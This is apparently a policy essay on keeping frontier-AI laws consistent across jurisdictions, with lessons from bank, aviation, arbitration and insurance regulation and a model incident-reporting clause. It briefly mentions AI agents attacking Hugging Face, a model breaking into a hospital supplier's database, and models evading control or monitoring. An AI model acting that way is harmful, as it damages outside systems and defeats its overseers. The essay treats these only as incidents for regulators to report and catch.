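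Gluck notes that in California itself, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and their developers and makes recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by January 1, 2027. Legislators can ignore them. Even if they agree at once and pass an ordinary bill that year, nothing will change for companies until January 2028. This keeps elected representatives in charge of who has to obey the law, but a threshold can stay wrong for a long time if legislators don't have time to pass a bill correcting it.

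New York's office can act without the legislature. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department has already used guidance to set the deadline for large developers' internal-use summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

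Formal rules take longer. The department took about fifteen months to revise its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, from the first published draft in July 2022 to the final version in November 2023. An agency is therefore not always faster than a legislature that acts quickly, but it can start work without waiting for a politician to take an interest. However, voters cannot remove the officials who write the rules, and the companies they regulate are likely to submit more comments than anyone else.

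The EU lets the European Commission change the scope of its rules in two ways. The Commission can respond to a single surprising model by designating it as posing systemic risk, even if it is below the computing threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also respond to a general trend, such as cheaper training, by changing the threshold through a delegated act. The European Parliament or the member states' Council can block this kind of regulation within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

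American states can't easily copy the veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not cancel an executive decision on its own, and courts in several states have taken a similar view of their own legislatures. A state could get much the same result with an expiry date. The agency could change the threshold by rule, within a range set in the statute, but the change would lapse after two years unless the legislature enacted it.

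Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, force a review in the same way. They are risky for a whole statute because the legislature may miss the date for reasons unrelated to the law's merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies that shared information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. It lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025. A similar lapse in a frontier-AI law would suspend incident reporting, so an incident during the gap might go unreported.

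Rapid updates are most valuable, and least dangerous, for forms and for numbers such as computing thresholds. If an agency lowers a computing threshold too far, some companies file unnecessary reports until it raises the threshold again. A power to halt a model or cap a company's research can do much more damage if officials misuse it, so the legislature should create it and define its limits. Once the power exists, officials have to be able to use it quickly. California's recommendations broadly follow this division, with legislators creating the shutdown power, officials deciding when to use it and a court reviewing the decision afterwards.

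### How bank regulators review each other

Even if every state updates its rules, someone still has to check that they remain equivalent. Bank regulators have the most developed method. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, writes banking standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold. The standards have no legal force, but each member promises to put them into its own law. In 2012 the Committee began reviewing whether members had done so.

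A review goes roughly like this:

1. The jurisdiction under review fills in a detailed questionnaire that matches its rules to the Basel text.
2. A team of experts from other members compares the two texts and lists every deviation.
3. The team visits the country and questions its regulators, some of its banks and outsiders such as auditors.
4. It collects figures from banks to estimate how much each deviation changes their capital ratios, or could change them later. Where there are no figures, it uses judgement.
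5. The jurisdiction can amend its rules before a cut-off date, and the team counts the amendments.
6. Other experts review the draft, the Committee approves the grades and publishes the report, and the jurisdiction adds a response.

Each part of the rules, and the set as a whole, receives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Small departures barely change the grades, but one with a large effect on capital can lower the overall grade.

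In December 2014, for example, the EU was graded materially non-compliant overall, even though 12 of its 14 components were compliant or largely compliant. One of the two lower grades was for the rules that let banks use their own models of credit risk, partly because the EU had reduced the capital required for loans to small businesses. The rules on derivatives were graded non-compliant. The EU had exempted banks from holding capital against the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party looks less likely to pay, when that party was a government, a pension fund or most kinds of ordinary company.

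The United States got a better grade, largely compliant, in the same month. Two of its components, on securitisation and on the standard method for market risk, were materially non-compliant, partly because the Basel text used credit ratings, which Congress had banned federal rules from relying on after the 2008 financial crisis.

The EU did not then correct its two main deviations. In 2019 it extended the discount for small-business loans to larger loans, and its revised bank rules, which began to apply in 2025, kept the derivatives exemption. Congress had not lifted the ban on credit ratings by then either. Unlike the accreditation scheme that American insurance regulators run, the Committee cannot punish a member for a bad grade.

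The reviews had more influence before publication. Members often corrected smaller deviations during the review, before the cut-off date, to improve their grade. So a public grade seems to be good at fixing mistakes and differences that nobody at home cares about, but it is much less effective against differences that a legislature chose on purpose. For the frontier-AI laws, a public grade would probably be enough to correct Illinois's wrong section number but not to make New York adopt whistleblower rules.

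### What a review of the rules misses

The Basel reviews grade the text of the rules, not how well supervisors enforce them. They graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities stated that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, and four days later they had to arrange its emergency sale to UBS. This did not make the grade wrong, because it covered only the rules, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about the bank or its supervisors.

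A review can also miss a weakness that falls outside its scope. The Committee's reviews cover the rules for large international banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in the same month, was not one of these banks, and US regulators had exempted banks of its type from the main liquidity rule in 2019.

Identically worded rules can also produce different results. In a study published in 2013, the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences in assessment alone could raise or lower the ratio by as much as two percentage points. Most banks differed by less, but two banks under the same rules could still report quite different levels of safety.

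A review of only the text of New York's law would have rated it highly in September 2026, the same month the state announced the first full-time employee of the office that has to apply it (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state has since opened a portal for company filings and a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test AI models. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. None of this appears in the statute, and it will probably affect safety more than whether a law says "approaches" or "handles".

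A review of frontier-AI regimes should therefore include a test modelled on the Committee's hypothetical loans. Reviewers could write twenty imaginary incidents and send them to every state's agency and to several developers. Each would say whether it considers the incident reportable, when the report is due and what it would do next. Differences between the answers would expose vague definitions and untrained staff before a real incident did. One of the twenty should closely resemble the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the present definitions deal with it poorly.

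The reviewers should also ask each agency how many of its staff have tested a model, how soon someone reads a report after it arrives, and how often the agency has asked a company a follow-up question. An agency that has received ten reports and asked no questions about them is probably storing them without using them.

### Notified differences in aviation

A full review takes months, and changes between reviews may go unnoticed. International aviation has a simpler rule that works continuously. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country may depart from an international standard, but it must immediately tell the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the standards. When ICAO amends a standard, a country that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to report the difference. ICAO then informs the other countries.

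ICAO's online system sorts differences between national rules and its standards into three groups: rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that differ in character but aim at the same result, and rules that are less protective, which includes not applying the standard at all. Pilots and airlines can then find out where local practice departs from the standard, which matters more to them than the reason.

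This arrangement lets countries differ from the standards and makes the differences visible. Reporting a difference is much easier for a country than changing its law. But the arrangement relies on countries to report on themselves, and some file late or not at all, so a country with no listed differences may follow every standard or may never have checked whether it does. ICAO therefore also audits how well countries oversee aviation safety, including whether they have enough qualified inspectors.

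### A register for frontier AI

California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut could set up a similar register without passing a law. Each state would name one official to maintain its entries. Each entry would list the provision, the version of SB 53 it came from, what the state changed and why, and whether the result is stricter, different or weaker. Connecticut's missing reference to models that evade control would be listed as weaker, and its officials could explain whether the legislature intended to leave it out.

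The 60-day rule is also worth copying. If California changes its definition of an incident in 2027, officials in the other states would have two months to publish whether their own definitions still match. If they don't, the officials could not promise that their legislatures would act, but they could tell companies and researchers the date from which the totals are no longer comparable, and tell legislators that they need to decide whether to adopt the change.

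The states' incident totals also can't simply be added together, because a company will usually report the same incident to all three states. If developers report four incidents in a year, each to every state, the states' figures add up to 12. Since California publishes only anonymised and aggregated information, nobody outside government can tell that there were only four incidents. A shared reference number would solve this. The developer would get the number with its first filing and put it on the others, and each state would publish how many of its incidents also appear in another state's count.

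### Passing New York's reports to other states

Most states have no frontier-AI law and will receive no reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York send them the reports it receives, through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural starting point because its oversight office is part of the state's financial regulator and may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities.

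The internal-use summaries might be the more valuable part, because a state that knows only about public products would be the last to learn of a danger from an unreleased model. Narayan points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released.

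The proposal also avoids most of the delay in version drift, because Ohio would not need to copy a definition, set up a portal or persuade a developer to register. It would still need to find someone who can understand the reports, as would a small country that copies the reporting duty. Several states could share one reader and split the salary.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing incident reports between states. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the legislature wrote the exemption for reports submitted to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a copy from New York might not qualify. Other states may have no exemption at all. New York's exemption for internal-use reports cites the wrong section of its act, and legislators should correct that before New York's office sends anything.

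Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 state offices independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a year (an invented figure), the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With five offices it would be about 5%. New York could therefore send every state a short summary without technical details, and give the full report only to states that need it and have signed a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency the summary would still provide most of the benefit, because a hospital that uses the affected model needs to know to switch it off but doesn't need to know how the model got past its monitoring.

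## Writing a standard that others can adopt and adapt

Legislators in New York and Illinois had to rework California's law before they could use it, and they introduced a few cross-reference errors in the process. A standard's drafters can spare adopters most of that work by deciding in advance which words adopters should keep, which they should fill in and which they can leave out.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written texts for this purpose for decades. Its 1985 Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration covers private proceedings in which companies have a dispute settled by someone they choose instead of a court. As UNCITRAL (2007) explains in a guide to its work, a treaty suits subjects on which governments want nearly identical law, because a country that joins can change very little. A model law suits subjects on which countries will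 need to adjust the text, and it is easier to negotiate. The commission still asks countries to change as little as possible. In its explanatory note to the arbitration law, UNCITRAL reasons that foreign companies will have more confidence in a country's law if they can see that it follows the common text.

### A fixed core and optional parts

The core is the part that every adopter keeps word for word. In a frontier-AI standard, it should contain the definitions, the incident categories and the report form, because these most need to match across jurisdictions. The author can then add optional modules, each a complete set of provisions on one subject, such as audits. Without modules, a legislature that objects to one duty has to reject the whole text or work out for itself which provisions to remove.

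The International Codes use appendices as modules. An appendix to the International Residential Code has no force unless the adopting ordinance names it. The appendices cover subjects such as very small houses, straw-bale walls and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground in some places. A city with little radon doesn't have to delete anything, but a city with high radon levels goes without the radon appendix if its ordinance adopts the code by title alone. Appendices therefore suit provisions that many adopters can do without. A provision that most adopters need should go in the main text, marked as one they may remove.

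The author should also list the provisions that depend on one another, so that nobody removes a clause that another clause relies on. UNCITRAL's 2007 guide describes the articles of the arbitration law as interdependent and recommends changing very little in them. It describes the commission's model law on electronic commerce as more conceptual, and countries have combined that law's provisions in different ways. If SB 53 had come with a list of dependencies, Illinois legislators would probably have caught a problem in their own act. They copied California's whistleblower section but also wrote that the act creates no private right to sue.

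### Brackets, blanks and minimum levels

Brackets contain suggestions that the adopter may replace, while blanks are for details the author cannot know. Article 6 of the arbitration law has a blank for the court that will supervise arbitrations. The International Residential Code has a table of blanks where each city enters its snow load, wind speed and frost depth. Blanks keep adopters from copying the name of another jurisdiction's agency into their own statute. They also suit penalties, as long as the author explains that a fine should cost a company more than compliance would. Such a note might have made a legislature hesitate to set a fine as low as Connecticut's $1,000.

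Bracketing a number can also be useless, as in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. Tsalidis puts the figure of 10^26 operations in brackets, but the bill also covers any company that controls a frontier model, however little computing power it used. A state that raised the figure to 10^27 to exempt smaller companies would therefore exempt hardly anyone. Before bracketing a number, the author should check what changing it would do.

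Some bracketed provisions need a limit on how far adopters can change them. Under a footnote to Article 35 of the arbitration law, the conditions for enforcing an arbitrator's decision are maximums, so a country that asks for less paperwork is still in line with the model. A safety standard can instead set minimum levels of protection, so that a state can exceed them and still comply but cannot claim to follow the standard if it falls short.

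Low-capacity adopters also need lighter duties, but these should be lighter for the government, not for developers. A clause that lets a poor country share a technical expert with its neighbours or delay the law's start may help it a lot, while letting OpenAI report later does nothing for it.

### Commentary and version numbers

Commentary explains the purpose of each clause, so that adopters who change the wording know what the clause was meant to do. UNCITRAL's guides to enactment also identify provisions that governments may have to vary. UNCITRAL's (2012) guide to its model law on public procurement separates comments on policy from comments on putting the law into practice, because legislators and purchasing officials need different things. It also explains what changed from the 1994 version and why, so countries with the older text can use it as a change log.

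The Future of Life Institute's bill has a section of findings but no commentary on individual clauses. Commentary would have been useful in California's law, which requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each topic. New York's drafters would have known whether replacing that word with "handles" was an improvement if they had had a sentence explaining why it was chosen.

Version numbers and a change log let adopters see that they have fallen behind, but adopters may still not update. UNCITRAL revised its 1985 model arbitration law in 2006, adding an article on interpretation, a looser rule on the form of an arbitration agreement and a long chapter on temporary orders. The UN General Assembly recommended that countries consider adopting either the revised articles or the whole revised text, so a country with the 1985 law could update it without starting again. Yet UNCITRAL's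 list of enactments marks only about 50 of 127 jurisdictions as having the 2006 version. Argentina, Uruguay and the United Arab Emirates are not among them, though all three passed laws in 2018.

The older arbitration law still works, so this delay does little harm. A frontier-AI standard would need a more detailed log. For each change, the author should state whether it makes the law stricter, whether it affects comparisons between jurisdictions, and which exact words an adopter must replace.

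### What counts as an enactment

UNCITRAL counts 93 countries and 127 jurisdictions as having adopted the arbitration law, which would make it one of the most successful model laws ever written. The number of jurisdictions is higher because the list counts parts of some countries separately. Australia has nine entries, one for its federal law and eight for its states and territories. Eight American states are on the list, including California and Illinois.

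In December 2020 UNCITRAL (2020) counted 84 countries and 117 jurisdictions with legislation "based on" the model law. The current list covers legislation "based on or influenced by" it. Some of the increase is real, because Sierra Leone, Malawi and others have passed laws since 2020, but the looser wording may account for part of it. UNCITRAL also warns that the list includes only the enactments it has heard about, and that readers must check each law to see how far it departs from the model. UNCITRAL (2026) notes that countries have used the text of its procurement and cross-border insolvency model laws to varying extents.

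UNCITRAL reported in its 2007 guide that countries had made relatively few changes to the arbitration law, but it was judging its own work and gave no figures. One common change, mentioned in Cuniberti's encyclopedia entry *UNCITRAL Model Law*, was that several countries deleted a rule letting the parties to a purely domestic arbitration opt into the law. This did not affect foreign companies, so it did little to reduce uniformity where it mattered.

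Drafters of a frontier-AI standard should decide what counts as adoption before any jurisdiction adopts it. They should list jurisdictions that keep the core unchanged separately from those that only borrow ideas. Otherwise sponsors will have an incentive to count both as adopters, and a company will not be able to tell from the total how many definitions it has to learn.

### Giving governments a reason to adopt

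A familiar arbitration law can help a country attract business. A frontier-AI standard mostly creates duties, so whoever writes one has to offer adopters some other benefit.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of American state insurance regulators, writes model laws, including ones on insurers' solvency, and accredits state insurance departments. To be accredited, a state must have laws that are substantially similar to certain NAIC models, such as the one on how much capital an insurer must hold. A state can use its own wording as long as it keeps the significant elements. Every five years a team reviews the department in full, including its staff and its examinations of insurers. Other states generally rely on an accredited department's examinations instead of repeating them. If a state lost its accreditation, insurers based there could face extra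 examinations at their own expense, which gives them a reason to lobby for the model laws. Every state is now accredited.

The NAIC's bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, spread without that pressure. It tells insurers to have a written programme for governing their use of AI, managing its risks and overseeing vendors. An insurance commissioner can issue it without the legislature's approval, which made adoption much easier. According to NAIC (2026), 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by May 1, 2026. The dates in that list show that 21 of the 25 adopted it in 2024, three in February and March 2025, and only Hawaii since then.

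*Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), a review by the law firm Quarles, found little or no material change in the versions states adopted. However, the NAIC warns that its map does not show whether a state's text contains every element of the model. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance instead. Because these include three of the four most populous states, the number of adoptions overstates the bulletin's share of the market. Colorado's rules for life insurers are more prescriptive than the bulletin, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024).

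It is also unclear how much difference the bulletin has made. In spring 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no sign yet of significant enforcement. A text that a regulator can adopt by signing a letter will spread quickly, but adopting it that way shows very little commitment.

Frontier-AI regulators could borrow the accreditation idea on a small scale. States that keep the common definition of an incident and have someone qualified to read reports could use a shared pool of reports and accept each other's licensed auditors. A state that changed the definition would lose both benefits, and its own officials would notice the loss.

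### The privacy act that states passed over

The Uniform Law Commission has also written a standard for a fast-moving technology, and it went badly. After two years of work, the commissioners approved the *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2021) by 52 votes to 1. The act used some of the devices described above. It put the size thresholds in brackets for each state to set, as Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021) notes, and accepted compliance with other privacy laws that gave similar protection.

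According to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC’s Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*, more than a year later members of the commission had got the act introduced in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia, but no legislature had adopted it. Nebraska passed a privacy law in 2024, but modeled it on Texas's.

States have repeatedly copied each other's privacy bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Trends* describes dozens of nearly identical bills based on California's 2018 act, and many more based on a Washington bill that the state's legislature never passed. Virginia enacted a version of the Washington bill in 2021, and other states then copied Virginia. The bills pending in March 2026 largely mimicked earlier state laws, according to DLA Piper's *U.S. privacy laws legislative update* (2026). That June, Vermont became the 23rd state with a comprehensive privacy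 law, by the count in LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*.

Consumer groups blame the uniform act's weakness. Schroeder (2022) objected in *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy* that the act gave people no right to have their data deleted, allowed targeted advertising without consent and barred private lawsuits. Harvey Perlman, who chaired the drafting committee, said in IAPP's *Skepticism clouds ULC's pitch for uniform state privacy legislation* that lower compliance costs would let the act cover more businesses and so protect consumers more overall.

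Weakness probably explains less of a standard's failure to spread than the critics think, because the Virginia model spread even though advocates call it weak too. According to the advocacy group Issue One (2026), that model also had help from industry groups, which supply legislatures with ready-made bill language to entrench it.

Unfamiliar wording is a better explanation. The act divided companies into "collecting controllers" and "third-party controllers", and uses of data into compatible and incompatible ones. Perlman had a sensible reason for the first distinction, since people know which shop they gave their data to but not who bought it afterwards. But legislators and lawyers had already learned other terms. Business groups and consumer advocates both objected to how far the act departed from existing bills, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) did so while it was still a draft.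 By the time the commission finished, California, Virginia and Colorado had privacy laws.

The act was also hard to adopt in part. The commission meant states to enact it as written, and Maureen Mahoney of Consumer Reports told IAPP that its parts were so interconnected that removing one would be difficult.

These explanations come mostly from the act's opponents, and one failure cannot show which mattered most. But it does show that brackets and an equivalence clause are not enough to get a text adopted when it arrives late and uses unfamiliar terms. UNCITRAL has sometimes written common rules for new technology before national laws could diverge, which its 2007 guide calls "preventive" harmonisation. It is too late for that in frontier AI, at least in the United States. Anyone writing a standard now should start with SB 53's definitions, because three states already use them.

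### An incident-reporting clause, redrafted

Incident reporting is a good subject for a short model clause, since Ziosi and colleagues expect governments to want such reports even if they reject the rest of California's approach. The clause could look like this:

A model standard for incident reporting can mark which provisions an adopting jurisdiction may change. In version 1.0 of this example, Section 1 is fixed. It defines a critical safety incident as an event in any of California's four categories, copied word for word, or an event in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone is harmed. Section 2 requires a frontier developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The jurisdiction may shorten this deadline but not extend it. Section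 3 leaves a blank for the body that receives the reports, which must name an official to read them and a deputy, and Section 4 leaves a blank for the maximum civil penalty for each violation. Module A is optional and applies only if the enacting law names it. It requires the developer to log every event it considered reporting, with its reasons for reporting it or not. Each year an independent auditor must check a sample of the log against Section 1 and send the unredacted results to the body named in Section 3.

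A complete text would also need the definition of a frontier model, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the standard report form. The author could take all three from California.

The commentary on Section 2 would explain that the clock starts at reasonable belief so that a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. The dependency list would note that Module A needs Sections 1 and 3 but that the four sections can operate without the module. The duty to keep a log is in the module because the auditor is the one who needs the log, and a legislature might adopt the audit and forget the log if the duty were in a separate section.

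Suppose an American state with several developers adopts the clause, and so does the country of three million people whose telecoms regulator has never tested a model.

| Provision | American state | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | State technology office | Telecoms regulator, sharing a technical reader with two neighbours |
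| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, which the government may deduct from what it owes the company under public contracts |
| Audit module | Adopted | Left out |
| Start date | January 1 | When the regulator has named the reader and a deputy |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer finds good evidence that its AI model has broken into a hospital supplier's database. Nobody is hurt, so California's present law might not require a report. Under the model clause, the developer must report to the state by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and to the small country by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It sends both governments the same one-page report on Wednesday. Each government records one incident in the fifth category, so anyone can see that the two records mean the same thing.

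The small country also benefits from the state's audit, even though it left the audit requirement out of its own law. Suppose the company considers 200 events in a year, reports four and wrongly rejects another four. If the auditor checks a random 50 of the 196 rejected events, the chance of finding at least one of the mistakes is about 70%. Because the two laws use the same definition, any event the company should have reported to the state should also have been reported to the small country, and the state's technology office can pass the finding on. If the country had written its own definition, it would learn much less from the state's audit about whether the company was obeying the country's law.

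The clause cannot stop a legislature from setting a 15-day deadline. The law would still be valid, but the standard's author could refuse to list it as an adoption of version 1.0, and a shared register of differences would show the deadline as weaker.

### Do options invite divergence?

Critics could reply that a common text should not encourage people to change it. Each option lets legislators differ, and a standard with only eight independent yes-or-no options could turn into 256 different laws.

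The kind of option matters more than the number. If every module only adds duties and every bracket has a strictest value, a company can comply with all 256 laws by following every module at the strictest values. It may do more than some jurisdictions require, but it needs only one set of procedures. Alternatives that replace each other are riskier. Article 7 of the arbitration law offers countries two definitions of an arbitration agreement, and only one requires some record of the agreement's terms, so an unrecorded agreement could be valid in one country and invalid in another. A frontier-AI standard should not offer that kind of choice in its definitions.

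Legislatures also change a model law where its text doesn't invite changes, as the hundreds of local amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code showed. One section of that code covers who, besides the buyer, can rely on a seller's warranty. The original text had a single rule, and several states rewrote it, so in 1966 the code's sponsors offered three alternatives, ranging from the buyer's family and guests to anyone the product might be expected to affect. The alternatives did not produce uniformity, because some states still wrote their own versions, but a lawyer can now describe the law in most states by naming Alternative A, B or C.

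The privacy laws diverged even without official options. IAPP's *U.S. states leverage existing models of privacy legislation* found that nearly all the states used one structure but adjusted how much protection it gave. Nobody seems to have compared the same text with and without options, so options might increase the total variation while making it easier to track.

The critics are right that negotiators who cannot agree may bracket a question to avoid answering it, and a definition with three bracketed versions is hardly a common definition. They are also right that optional modules are easy targets for lobbyists, who only have to persuade a legislature to leave a module out, whereas removing a core duty means openly departing from the standard. So if a duty would be unenforceable without a particular check, that check belongs in the core. The author should keep each remaining option only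 if someone can name a real jurisdiction that needs it.
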